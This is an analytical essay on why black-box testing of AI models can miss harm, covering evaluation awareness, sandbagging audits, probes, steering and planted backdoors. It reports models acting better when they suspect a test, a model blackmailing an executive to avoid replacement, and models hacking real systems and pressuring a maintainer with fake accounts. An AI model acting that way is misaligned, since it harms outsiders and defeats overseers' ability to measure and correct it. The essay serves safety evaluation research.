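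Volkswagen's engineers deliberately designed software to detect emissions tests. Regulators tested diesel cars in a laboratory, with the car stationary on rollers and the driver following a fixed schedule of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in some Volkswagen diesels detected this test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

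The laboratory's measurements were accurate, and repeating them would have given the same result. In Srivastava's terms, the trigger was ordinary driving, so its frequency in tests (ε) was close to 0 and its frequency in use (δ) was close to 1.

Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014 by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on public roads. One Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35, and another by a factor of 5 to 20. The researchers could find the discrepancy without knowing about the software because they took their inputs from real use.

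### Awareness as a hidden variable

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to assume, that someone is testing it. A model may recognise a test and still behave as usual. Evaluators call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. A model may sandbag because its prompt tells it to, without recognising that it is in a test.

Ordinary sensitivity to context can also change a model's behaviour. A model may answer an exam question briefly and a worried parent at length because the wording differs, without classifying either message as a test. To show that test awareness affects behaviour, an evaluator has to show that the signs of testing caused the change, rather than some other difference between the prompts.

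Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* distinguishes between two things a model may suspect during a test. A model that suspects its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do to real people, which would make the test overestimate the danger. If it suspects instead that the evaluators want to see whether it behaves well, it may behave better than usual, and the test would then underestimate the danger.

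We can treat a model's classification of its situation as a hidden variable, like the part Z that only one of Ashby's two observers could see. Suppose that in each session the model either treats the situation as a test or treats it as real, and let:

- s be the share of test sessions that it treats as tests
- f be the share of real sessions that it treats as tests
- a be how often it does harm in sessions that it treats as tests
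- b be how often it does harm in sessions that it treats as real.

The rate of harm is then sa + (1 − s)b in testing and fa + (1 − f)b in use. Subtracting the first from the second gives

rate in use − rate in testing = (s − f)(b − a)

For example, suppose s is 90 per cent, f is 1 per cent, a is zero and b is 10 per cent. The evaluator then measures a harm rate of 1 per cent, while users experience a rate of 9.9 per cent. The trigger is a session that the model treats as real, so ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.99.

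The gap disappears if the model cannot distinguish tests from use (s = f) or if the distinction does not affect its behaviour (a = b). If a is larger than b, the gap reverses and the test overestimates the danger.

### How well models distinguish tests from use

Joe Needham and colleagues measured the first factor in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. Given a random transcript from a test and another from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test transcript the higher probability 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the human comparison group reached 92 per cent. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues were reporting that models had more commonly become able to distinguish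 tests from deployment.

Asking the question may make the model suspect a test when it otherwise would not have. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore measured awareness in two ways for Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. In simulated hacking exercises, the model raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend) in its written reasoning in 2 per cent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said in 45 per cent of its answers that the exercise was at least partly such a test. The true value of s could lie between these figures, or outside them if the written reasoning is incomplete.

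Neither figure is much use without f, the rate of false alarms. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that in 0.76 per cent of internal deployment traffic, a model reasoned as though the situation were a simulation. Even that small rate comes to 7,600 sessions in every million.

An agent can also look for clues that it is being tested. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an experiment in which the institute ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred one operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The experiment did not test whether such knowledge changes an agent's behaviour.

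OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests. The system card, OpenAI's report on its tests of the model, also described more signs that the model had detected it was being tested, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). This awareness complicates the comparison, because models with equal scores can behave differently in use. Suppose two models each do harm in 2 per cent of tests, but never in sessions they treat as tests. If the older model treats half of its tests as tests, it does harm in 4 per cent of the sessions it treats as real. If the newer model treats 80 per cent of its tests as tests, it does harm in 10 per cent of the sessions it treats as real.

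### Real systems that models treated as simulations

The first evidence on the second factor, b − a, was correlational. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 could blackmail a fictional executive who was about to replace it. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it stated that the scenario was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that it was in a test. This fits the idea that awareness of being tested improves behaviour, but the model might also have been more likely to call the scenario a test in runs where it was already disinclined to blackmail.

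In 2026 there were better experiments and an example of the opposite error. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents, covering seven test runs, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the task is to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. They were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems, probably all security companies' scanners, installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a company's live database.

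Mythos 5's reasoning described the internet as a simulation throughout. Anthropic first took this at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately. These copies classified 79 per cent of the evidence as coming from real systems, whereas the reasoning in the original run clearly acknowledged signs of a real system at only 1 per cent of its steps.

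Anthropic's researchers then restarted the run just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added signs that the network was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the network might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still acted outside the exercise in roughly 45 per cent of replays, about as often as before. It stopped publishing the package by that route only when a line stated unambiguously that the server was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22 per cent of replays.

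A second model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, responded more strongly. In the original run it had stopped attacking when it recognised a real company's name. Anthropic replayed the run from that point, sometimes inserting a sentence into the model's own reasoning:

| Change to the replay | Replays in which the model backed off within ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Neutral sentence inserted | 14% |
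| Sentence stating that the situation is real | 100% |
| Sentence stating that it is a simulation | 0% |

For this model b was much smaller than a, the reverse of the blackmail result, at least when the inserted sentence settled the question. Its attack in a simulation still matters, even if it correctly identified the simulation, because the incidents show that a model may also classify real systems as simulated, which makes f greater than zero. If a model did harm in half of the sessions it classified as simulations and in no others, a false-alarm rate of 0.76 per cent would mean 3,800 harmful sessions in every million real sessions. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning includes the claim that nothing is real.

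### Newer models that attacked less

AISI had its own incident in July 2026, this time with models that the evaluators had deliberately connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that the institute's researchers were at first unsure when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world.

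To find out, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the run with simulated tools. When a long task fills a model's context window, the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers inserted as many as 16 statements into that summary, saying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise or that the model was on the real internet. They either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. With about four statements added, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when it continued the task, it attacked in all 25 replays with 16 statements added. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25.

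An evaluator who had only asked questions would have predicted the opposite. The questions and the task are different inputs, so good answers to the questions don't show how the system will behave during the task. Answers may also depend on who seems to be reading them. In Anthropic's study, the share of Mythos 5's answers that acknowledged possible harm rose from 13 to 27 per cent when the question included a promise that operators would not see the reply.

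The institute also built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models on them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it did not, and how often it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking | Called tool results fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
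| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical barriers | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical barriers | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical barriers | under 10% |

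Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are newer than Mythos 5 and attacked far less. They also suspected an alignment test much more often. Either better training or greater awareness could explain the improvement, and the attack rates cannot separate the two. Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects a test, and attacks in 0.3 per cent of test runs overall, as Mythos 5.1 did. Each row below gives exactly that result:

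| Share of tests it treats as tests (s) | Attack rate when it treats the situation as real (b) |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 99.5% | 60% |

In the top row training has almost solved the problem, and in the bottom row the model is as dangerous in use as Mythos 5. The data determine the product (1 − s)b but neither factor, just as the pulse experiment on a linear system determined only the product bc. GPT-5.5 shows that there are other explanations too. It never attempted delivery, but mostly because it expected practical obstacles in its reasoning, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have attempted it.

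A model may suspect a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Mythos 5 identified the purpose of the exercise far more often when asked than in its own reasoning. So even if a newer model seldom attacked in runs with no written suspicion, that wouldn't show that better training, rather than awareness of the test, was the reason. A stronger experiment would keep the task the same and randomly vary the signs of testing. Researchers with access to a model's activations can also try to change its awareness directly, as the next section discusses.

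XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about the cause. Anthropic has some evidence that training is the cause. When its researchers added more alignment exercises to a model's training, the model showed less biased reasoning in an evaluation kept out of the training. This shows that training can improve test results, but the improvement was also measured in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently credit better alignment, which seems right on the present data.

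A second simulation by Anthropic recreated a misconfigured exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent, compared with 1 per cent or less in the institute's exercises. The two tests counted different actions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But an evaluator who had run only Anthropic's test would have formed a very different opinion of the newer models from one who had run only the institute's. In Anthropic's simulation, these models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

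### Realistic tests and replayed traffic

Evaluators can try to reduce s by making tests look real. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built simulated scenarios that none of the models they tested could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. But a test that looks real to one generation of models on one kind of task may not look real to newer models or on other tasks. In the same institute's hacking exercises a few months later, newer models often suspected that the exercises were not real. GPT-6 Astra so often called its tool results fabricated that the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the incident.

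For some risks, the most realistic test is also the most dangerous. The July exercise was convincing because it used the live internet, but that also meant the model could reach a stranger's project. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

Another approach is to raise f in the formula until it matches s. A developer could tell a deployed model that any session might be a test, or mix test sessions into ordinary traffic. This would help with a model that behaves better when it suspects its conduct is being tested, but it could cause the harm the developer wants to prevent if the model becomes reckless when it thinks nothing is real.

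Replaying deployment traffic avoids having to invent convincing inputs. The evaluator takes a random sample of real conversations, removes the old model's last reply from each, and has the new model write that reply. A trigger is therefore as common in testing as in use, so ε equals δ and, as the previous section showed, Srivastava's lower bound on the error is close to zero. Averaging ensures that the error itself is small, which a low bound alone does not. The mean harm over 10,000 independently drawn conversations, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a standard error of at most 0.005.

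The equality holds only for the part of the session that is real. Once an agent takes a step the old model did not, the evaluator has to simulate what the agent's tools return, and the agent may notice. The earlier replies in each conversation also came from the old model, so the new one starts from states it might not have reached by itself. Last month's traffic doesn't contain next month's dates, or what users will ask once they learn what the new model can do.

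### Monitoring in real use

A developer who monitors the released model avoids these difficulties. Every session is real, so ε equals δ by definition, and detecting tests doesn't help a model that behaves well only in them. Researchers in West Virginia caught Volkswagen this way. However, the harm can happen before anyone measures it.

Whether a developer can safely learn about a failure after release depends on the harm it does. If a failure occurs once in ten million sessions and a service handles a million sessions a day, the first failure will come after about ten days on average. Within a year the developer will have seen about 36, enough for a fair estimate of the rate. If each failure is a rude reply or a wrong refund, the developer can count them, apologise and retrain the model. If a single failure helps someone to release a pathogen, or lets a model copy its weights to a computer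 that nobody controls, the developer will learn of it too late to prevent the harm. Discovery also comes too late if the developer has published the model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Gradual counting works poorly for failures triggered by a date or a political crisis too, since many copies of the model might fail on the same day after months of clean records.

Releasing a model to a few users first limits the damage from common failures, but by the rule of three, 10,000 clean sessions exclude only failure rates above about three in 10,000. A monitor does more if it holds back suspicious actions until someone has checked them, because the developer then learns about the attempt without suffering the result. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught behaviour like that in its incidents. Its other monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event,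 would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

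## What mechanistic access adds, and what it leaves undetermined

An evaluator with mechanistic access can examine and change the computation behind a model's words. In Ashby's terms, opening the box adds dials to read and levers to move. The observer who could see part Z had one more dial than the colleague who had to reconstruct Z from past inputs.

Access to the inside of a system can let an engineer observe or control states that were previously out of reach, as in the two linear systems from earlier. The system with the hidden strain failed the observability test. Fitting a gauge to the strained component adds the row (0, 1) to the matrix C and raises the rank of the observability matrix from 1 to 2, so the engineer can watch the strain doubling before the component breaks. In the other system, no input could reach x₂. If the engineer opens the case and pushes on x₂ directly, this adds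 a column to B and makes the system controllable.

The internals of language models are unusually easy to observe but difficult to interpret. A developer has every weight exactly and can record activations without disturbing the computation, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers that each pass on 8,192 numbers for every token, which gives the developer about 655,000 unlabelled numbers per token to interpret.

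### Reading activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property of a model's processing from its activations. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, built one to predict whether a model's reply would be unsafe before the model had written any of it. They recorded the activations at one layer for the last token of each prompt, and had other models judge whether the reply was safe. They fitted a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum was high for prompts that led to unsafe replies and low for the others.

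They also built a probe for whether the request, rather than the reply, was harmful. When a user asked Llama-3.1-8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, the model refused. The harmful-request probe gave 0.998 and the unsafe-reply probe gave 0.069, and both were right. A developer who used the harmful-request probe to measure the model's safety would have counted a correct refusal as a failure.

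Two other tools need no labelled examples of the property being studied. A model's final step turns activations into scores for the next token, and the logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer. It can show words that score highly at that layer but do not appear in the output. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

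Reading the internal state could make a combination lock much easier to open. The lock's output gives no sign of progress, but its internal state changes after the first correct token. An evaluator who knew which activations held that state could find the tokens one at a time. This works only if the model checks the phrase token by token and the evaluator can find the right activations among hundreds of thousands.

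A probe might also measure evaluation awareness without asking the model about it, since asking can itself arouse suspicion. Researchers would fit the probe to activations from known tests and from real use. But tests are often formatted differently from real use, and Li and colleagues warn that format alone can reveal which group a prompt belongs to. They found a related fault in their own earlier data, where the item numbers in benchmark-style prompts were correlated with the labels, so they fixed the numbering and fitted new probes. Even a probe that separates tests from real use perfectly shows only that the activations differ between the two. The model may not treat that difference as a sign of testing, or act on it.

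### Altering activations

A researcher can test whether the model uses the information by changing it. A common method is steering, in which the researcher runs the model on pairs of contrasting prompts, such as honest and dishonest answers to the same question, and averages the differences in activations at some layer. Adding this average to the activations during a new conversation pushes the model towards honesty, and subtracting it pushes the model towards dishonesty. Steering can put a model into states that none of the evaluator's prompts would produce.

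In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Tim Hua and colleagues applied this method to evaluation awareness. They trained a model to add type hints (a kind of annotation) to its code when it believed it was being tested, but not in ordinary use. Steering it away from that belief made it write code as it would in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test.

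This kind of experiment could show whether Mythos 5.1 has a low attack rate because it was trained better or because it often recognises the tests. If steering completely removed this recognition and changed nothing else, the attack rate in tests would be the rate for sessions the model treats as real.

Steering may have unintended effects, though. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) steered models towards honesty and found that the models often admitted to misbehaviour they did not have. An evaluator who suppresses awareness and then sees more attacks has to rule out that the steering itself made the model reckless. Adding random vectors of the same size is a useful control. Hua's team knew how their model behaved in deployment because they had trained it, but an evaluator of a commercial model has no such knowledge to check results against.

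Different interventions can also give conflicting results about causes. Li and colleagues used three methods to measure how strongly an internal direction affected a model's response to each prompt. Results from two closely related methods correlated at 0.44 to 0.80, but results from the third, attribution patching, correlated with the other two at −0.20 to 0.05. This happened in all four model families they tested, so an evaluator's conclusion about what caused a reply could depend on which method they used.

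### Tracing a circuit

Researchers trace circuits to learn how the parts of a network work together. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a part of the network that connects inputs to outputs. A good circuit reproduces the behaviour in question without the rest of the network. Researchers then explain the circuit by assigning a meaning to each unit's activation.

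Here is a small network that detects whether exactly one of two inputs is on, a function called XOR:

| Inputs x and y | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit: max(0, x + y) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Second unit: max(0, x + y − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output: first − 2 × second | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One explanation is that the first unit detects whether at least one input is on, the second detects whether both are on, and the output combines them. Another is that the first unit already detects whether exactly one input is on, which it signals with an activation of exactly 1, and the output copies that result. Both explanations fit every column of the table, which covers every possible input, so no behavioural test can distinguish them.

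Swapping an activation can distinguish the two explanations. The researcher runs the network on 0, 0 but replaces the first unit's activation with 2, its value when both inputs are on. Under the first explanation, the output should be on, because the network should behave as if at least one input is on but not both. Under the second, the output should stay off, because the first unit's activation is 2 rather than 1. The output is 2, which matches the first explanation if we count anything above 0.5 as on. That explanation also correctly predicts the result of every other swap of this kind.

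In principle, the same method could test whether a model refuses to help with a weapon because it is averse to harm or because it expects approval. A researcher could reduce the expectation of approval and see whether the refusals stopped, but would first have to locate that expectation correctly.

### What auditors found with each kind of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* made the general case for deeper access in 2024. Auditors with the weights can use gradients to search for harmful inputs more efficiently than by trial and error. They can also fine-tune the model to reveal dormant capabilities, and test it without its filters. The paper also warned that a developer who knows the tests can correct a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

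*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) put more weight on what black-box access provides. It called such access the minimum for an informative audit, because the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee covers only the inputs the auditor tried and the states the system was in when they were tried.

Both papers argued mainly from what each kind of access makes possible. Researchers have since tested auditors on models with faults that only the researchers knew about. In one such test, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and not to reveal this aim. Four teams investigated the model, and three found the hidden aim. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success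 relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without that data failed. That team also lacked the weights, so the test doesn't establish which kind of access it needed more.

Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes a repeat of the exercise with an AI agent as the auditor. The agent found the hidden aim in only 13 per cent of attempts and tended to get stuck on early hypotheses. Combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to these successes. The researchers had used this exercise to develop the agent, so success rates may be lower in other cases.

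Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the task harder in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by including harmless models. One team built five models. Two were sandbaggers, which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and probes. They identified one sandbagger, missed the other, and wrongly labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers.

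Purely behavioural methods did badly because the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers. Probes did better, detecting one sandbagger on many tasks, but they also responded to the double negatives. The auditors then had another 80 hours during which they could fine-tune the models, and they classified two of the five correctly, the same score they would have got by labelling all five as sandbaggers.

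Fine-tuning was much better at removing the sandbagging than at identifying it. After training on a single correct answer from the test in question, both sandbagging models performed at their full ability. Some harmless models improved too, so the auditors could not treat improvement as proof of sandbagging. But a developer who only wants to measure a model's full ability does not need to know whether it was sandbagging. Training on other tests did not work, so the developer needs a correct answer for the right kind of task. The researchers caution that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that sandbag for their own reasons.

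In two further studies, the best methods did not use the model's internals. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model gave advice suited to the user's gender but denied knowing what it was. The most effective method was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In two of three settings, this and a related method uncovered the secret more than 90 per cent of the time. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders, which do use the internals, helped less, partly because a model can refuse a direct question without processing the secret.

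The researchers also found that an earlier version of their experiment had made the logit lens and sparse autoencoders look more effective than they were. They had trained two kinds of model almost entirely on examples related to the secret, which left unrealistically strong traces in the activations. They corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated text to the training data.

AuditBench, a larger benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, has 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery, invented citations and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. An AI agent could chat with each model, use one additional tool, and then make ten guesses about what was wrong. The table shows how often one of the guesses was right.

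| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, continuing plain text, or writing the user's next message | no | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three methods, with another model writing varied inputs | no | 51.6–58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed the internals raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit. They lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models trained most strongly against confessing. The agent often failed to use good evidence. For one model that cheated on programming tasks, a sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

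Some tools made a large difference in some cases. With chat alone, the agent identified a model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised this to eight, and prefilling with varied inputs raised it to 15. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, no tool that used the model's internals helped, but having the model write the user's messages helped because it invented users who worked at Anthropic.

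These results are good evidence that auditors should try simple behavioural methods before complicated internal ones, but weaker evidence that access to internals adds little. Researchers deliberately trained each fault into the models and checked that it appeared in their behaviour, whereas a fault with a secret trigger might not. The auditing agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger agent might make better use of the same readings. Prefilling also requires extra access that many public chatbots do not offer.

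Li and colleagues compared probes with judges, which are models that read the finished reply. Their original probes were 1.8 percentage points better than the best judge at recognising harmful requests and 1.0 point worse at predicting unsafe replies, measured by how often each method ranked a random pair correctly. The same kind of probe seemed to have an advantage of about 40 points when they compared it with a crude filter that looks for 16 patterns of refusal. A claim that probes beat behavioural methods therefore depends heavily on which behavioural method the researchers chose.

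The later unsafe-reply probe did better. Given one prompt that led to an unsafe reply from Llama and one that did not, it ranked them correctly 98.3 per cent of the time, and 97.3 per cent when both requests were harmful. For the three other model families, the figure was between 89 and 94 per cent. These results come from a separate experiment, so they can't be compared directly with the judges' scores. Other models also labelled which replies were unsafe. In one measurement, processing a prompt for a probe took about 1.2 per cent of the time needed to generate a reply and judge it.

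### Srivastava's probe theorem

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, the source of the earlier bounds on black-box testing, also has a theorem about probes. The model again behaves differently when its input contains a trigger, and the probe tries to detect this from the internals. The theorem uses these quantities:

- α₀ is the share of inputs without the trigger that the probe correctly leaves unflagged.
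- α₁ is the share of inputs with the trigger that it correctly flags.
- γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1 is the quality of the probe, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.
- ε_R is the largest acceptable error in the estimate of the model's average loss in deployment.
- η is the acceptable probability of a larger error.

According to the theorem, an evaluator can meet this standard with m samples if

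m ≥ 18/(γ²ε_R²) · log(12/η)

where log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the probe is right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of input, so that γ is 0.8. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent probability, m is about 15,400. The evaluator needs that many inputs from deployment and the same number again from the test distribution, about 30,800 in all.

The formula does not contain ε, the frequency of triggers in tests, which made black-box testing so unreliable. Most of this improvement comes from the inputs, so comparing the probe with black-box testing is unfair. The theorem gives the evaluator inputs from deployment, which the black-box tester did not have. With the same inputs, a black-box tester could judge the model's replies and average the losses. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava also uses, about 185 inputs would be enough.

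The theorem uses deployment inputs only for probe readings, which estimate how common triggers are, and takes the losses from test inputs. This would be an advantage for an evaluator who can see what users type but cannot judge the harm that follows. However, the test inputs then have to reveal how harmful the model is when the trigger is present. If one test input in 10,000 contains the trigger, a sample of 15,400 will include about 1.5 such inputs on average, and there is about a 21 per cent chance that it will include none. The probe will flag about 1,540 inputs, nearly all of them by mistake, so their average loss gives almost no information about the trigger. The proof does not account for this, because it treats each group's average as if it came from all m samples. The guarantee therefore fails when triggers are rare in tests, which is the case that the rest of the paper is about.

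The correction for the probe's mistakes also contains an algebraic error, which would matter even if triggers were common. Suppose 10 per cent of inputs contain the trigger, and the loss is 1 with it and 0 without it. Half of the flagged inputs are then false alarms, so the average loss on flagged inputs is 0.5. The correction should recover the true loss of 1 on inputs with the trigger, but it gives 0.56. The final estimate of the deployment loss is 0.012 instead of 0.1, however many samples the evaluator collects. Weighting the average losses on flagged and unflagged inputs by each group's share of all inputs would avoid this error.

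A probe can still help an evaluator who already knows how much harm the trigger causes, perhaps from an earlier incident, and wants to know how often the trigger occurs in use. With γ at 0.8, about 290 probe readings on deployment inputs are enough, and nobody has to judge any replies. But to know α₁, the evaluator must have tested the probe on examples of the trigger, so the theorem is no help in finding new failures.

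### Complete data and several explanations

Complete access to a system does not guarantee understanding, as the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated all of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and game consoles, while it ran three video games. They could record every one of its about 3,500 transistors and switch off any of them. They then analysed the processor with standard neuroscience methods, as if they did not know how it worked.

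Jonas and Kording applied neuroscience methods to a microprocessor and found plenty of structure. Switching off certain transistors stopped Donkey Kong but not the other two games they tested. Each of these transistors does a simple job that is unrelated to any particular game but that Donkey Kong happened to depend on, so it would be misleading to call them "Donkey Kong transistors". Some transistors also seemed to respond to the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although they did not process brightness in any meaningful sense. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods did not reveal how the processor handles information, which engineers already understood.

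We can correctly predict that removing a "Donkey Kong transistor" will stop Donkey Kong, but we can't rely on the label to predict what the transistor will do in a fourth game. Likewise, an evaluator who finds activations that control deception in one set of tests may be able to suppress deception in those tests without knowing whether the same activations control it elsewhere.

A further problem is that several explanations can meet the usual standards, even in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then looked for every such explanation. Many different circuits each reproduced the behaviour perfectly on their own, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. They also tested two candidate algorithms with swaps like the one described above. Both passed every swap, and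 each fitted several different places in the network.

Redundancy is one way this can happen. If a network computes the answer by two different routes, and either result is enough to produce the output, each route is a circuit that fully reproduces the behaviour by itself. A researcher who finds one route and disables it will see no change in behaviour. The weight symmetries discussed earlier leave several sets of weights possible for one function. Here the researcher knows the weights exactly but still has to choose between accounts of what they do.

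Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers may not need a unique explanation if they only want to predict or control the network. This seems reasonable for many engineering purposes. It is less adequate for claims about motives, because two explanations that agree on every tested swap might describe different aims and make different predictions about the network after further training.

Ashby made the more general point that every opened box contains further black boxes, so at some level the investigator has to rely on inputs and outputs again. Even on a bicycle, the cyclist can see the links between the pedals and the wheel but not the forces between atoms that hold those links together. This does no harm with a bicycle chain, because a metal link behaves the same way in almost all conditions a cyclist will meet. A feature in a language model is less dependable. Researchers label it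 from a sample of texts that activate it, so the label depends on which texts they tried, and the problem of the empty cell also arises inside the model.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A malicious trainer can create a worse problem than ambiguity. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a contractor to train a model for approving loans. The contractor hides a backdoor in the model and sells customers a way to guarantee approval by changing a few digits of their applications, such as the last digits of the loan amount. The bank can test the model as much as it likes before using it and still miss the backdoor.

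Their first construction works for any model. The contractor adds a component that checks whether certain digits of the input form a valid digital signature, and changes the model's decision if they do. Without the secret key, nobody with realistic computing power can find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. This hides the backdoor only from people who test the model's outputs. An inspector who read the weights might notice the signature checker, but still could not forge a signature to trigger the backdoor.

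The second construction hides the backdoor from inspectors who have the weights, the architecture and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer has random weights that training never changes. Each unit computes the cosine of 2π times a weighted sum of the inputs. An honest trainer draws the weights from a bell curve. The malicious trainer draws them so that moving an input a certain distance in one secret direction changes every weighted sum by roughly a whole number plus a half. This reverses the sign of every cosine, which flips the model's decision. For example, if the change is 3.5, a unit that computed cos(2π × 0.1), or 0.81, now computes cos(2π × 3.6), or −0.81.

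The weights look like ordinary random numbers in every direction except the secret one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an inspector who could reliably tell them from honestly generated weights could solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. They give a similar proof, under a different assumption, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. In both cases the contractor follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

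No such proof exists for a full language model, and the theorem concerns deliberately planted backdoors, so it is no reason to expect undetectable triggers to arise by accident. But it does rule out any guarantee that someone with all the weights can always find a backdoor by inspecting them. This kind of lock may also lack the step-by-step internal state that made the ten-token code easy to find.

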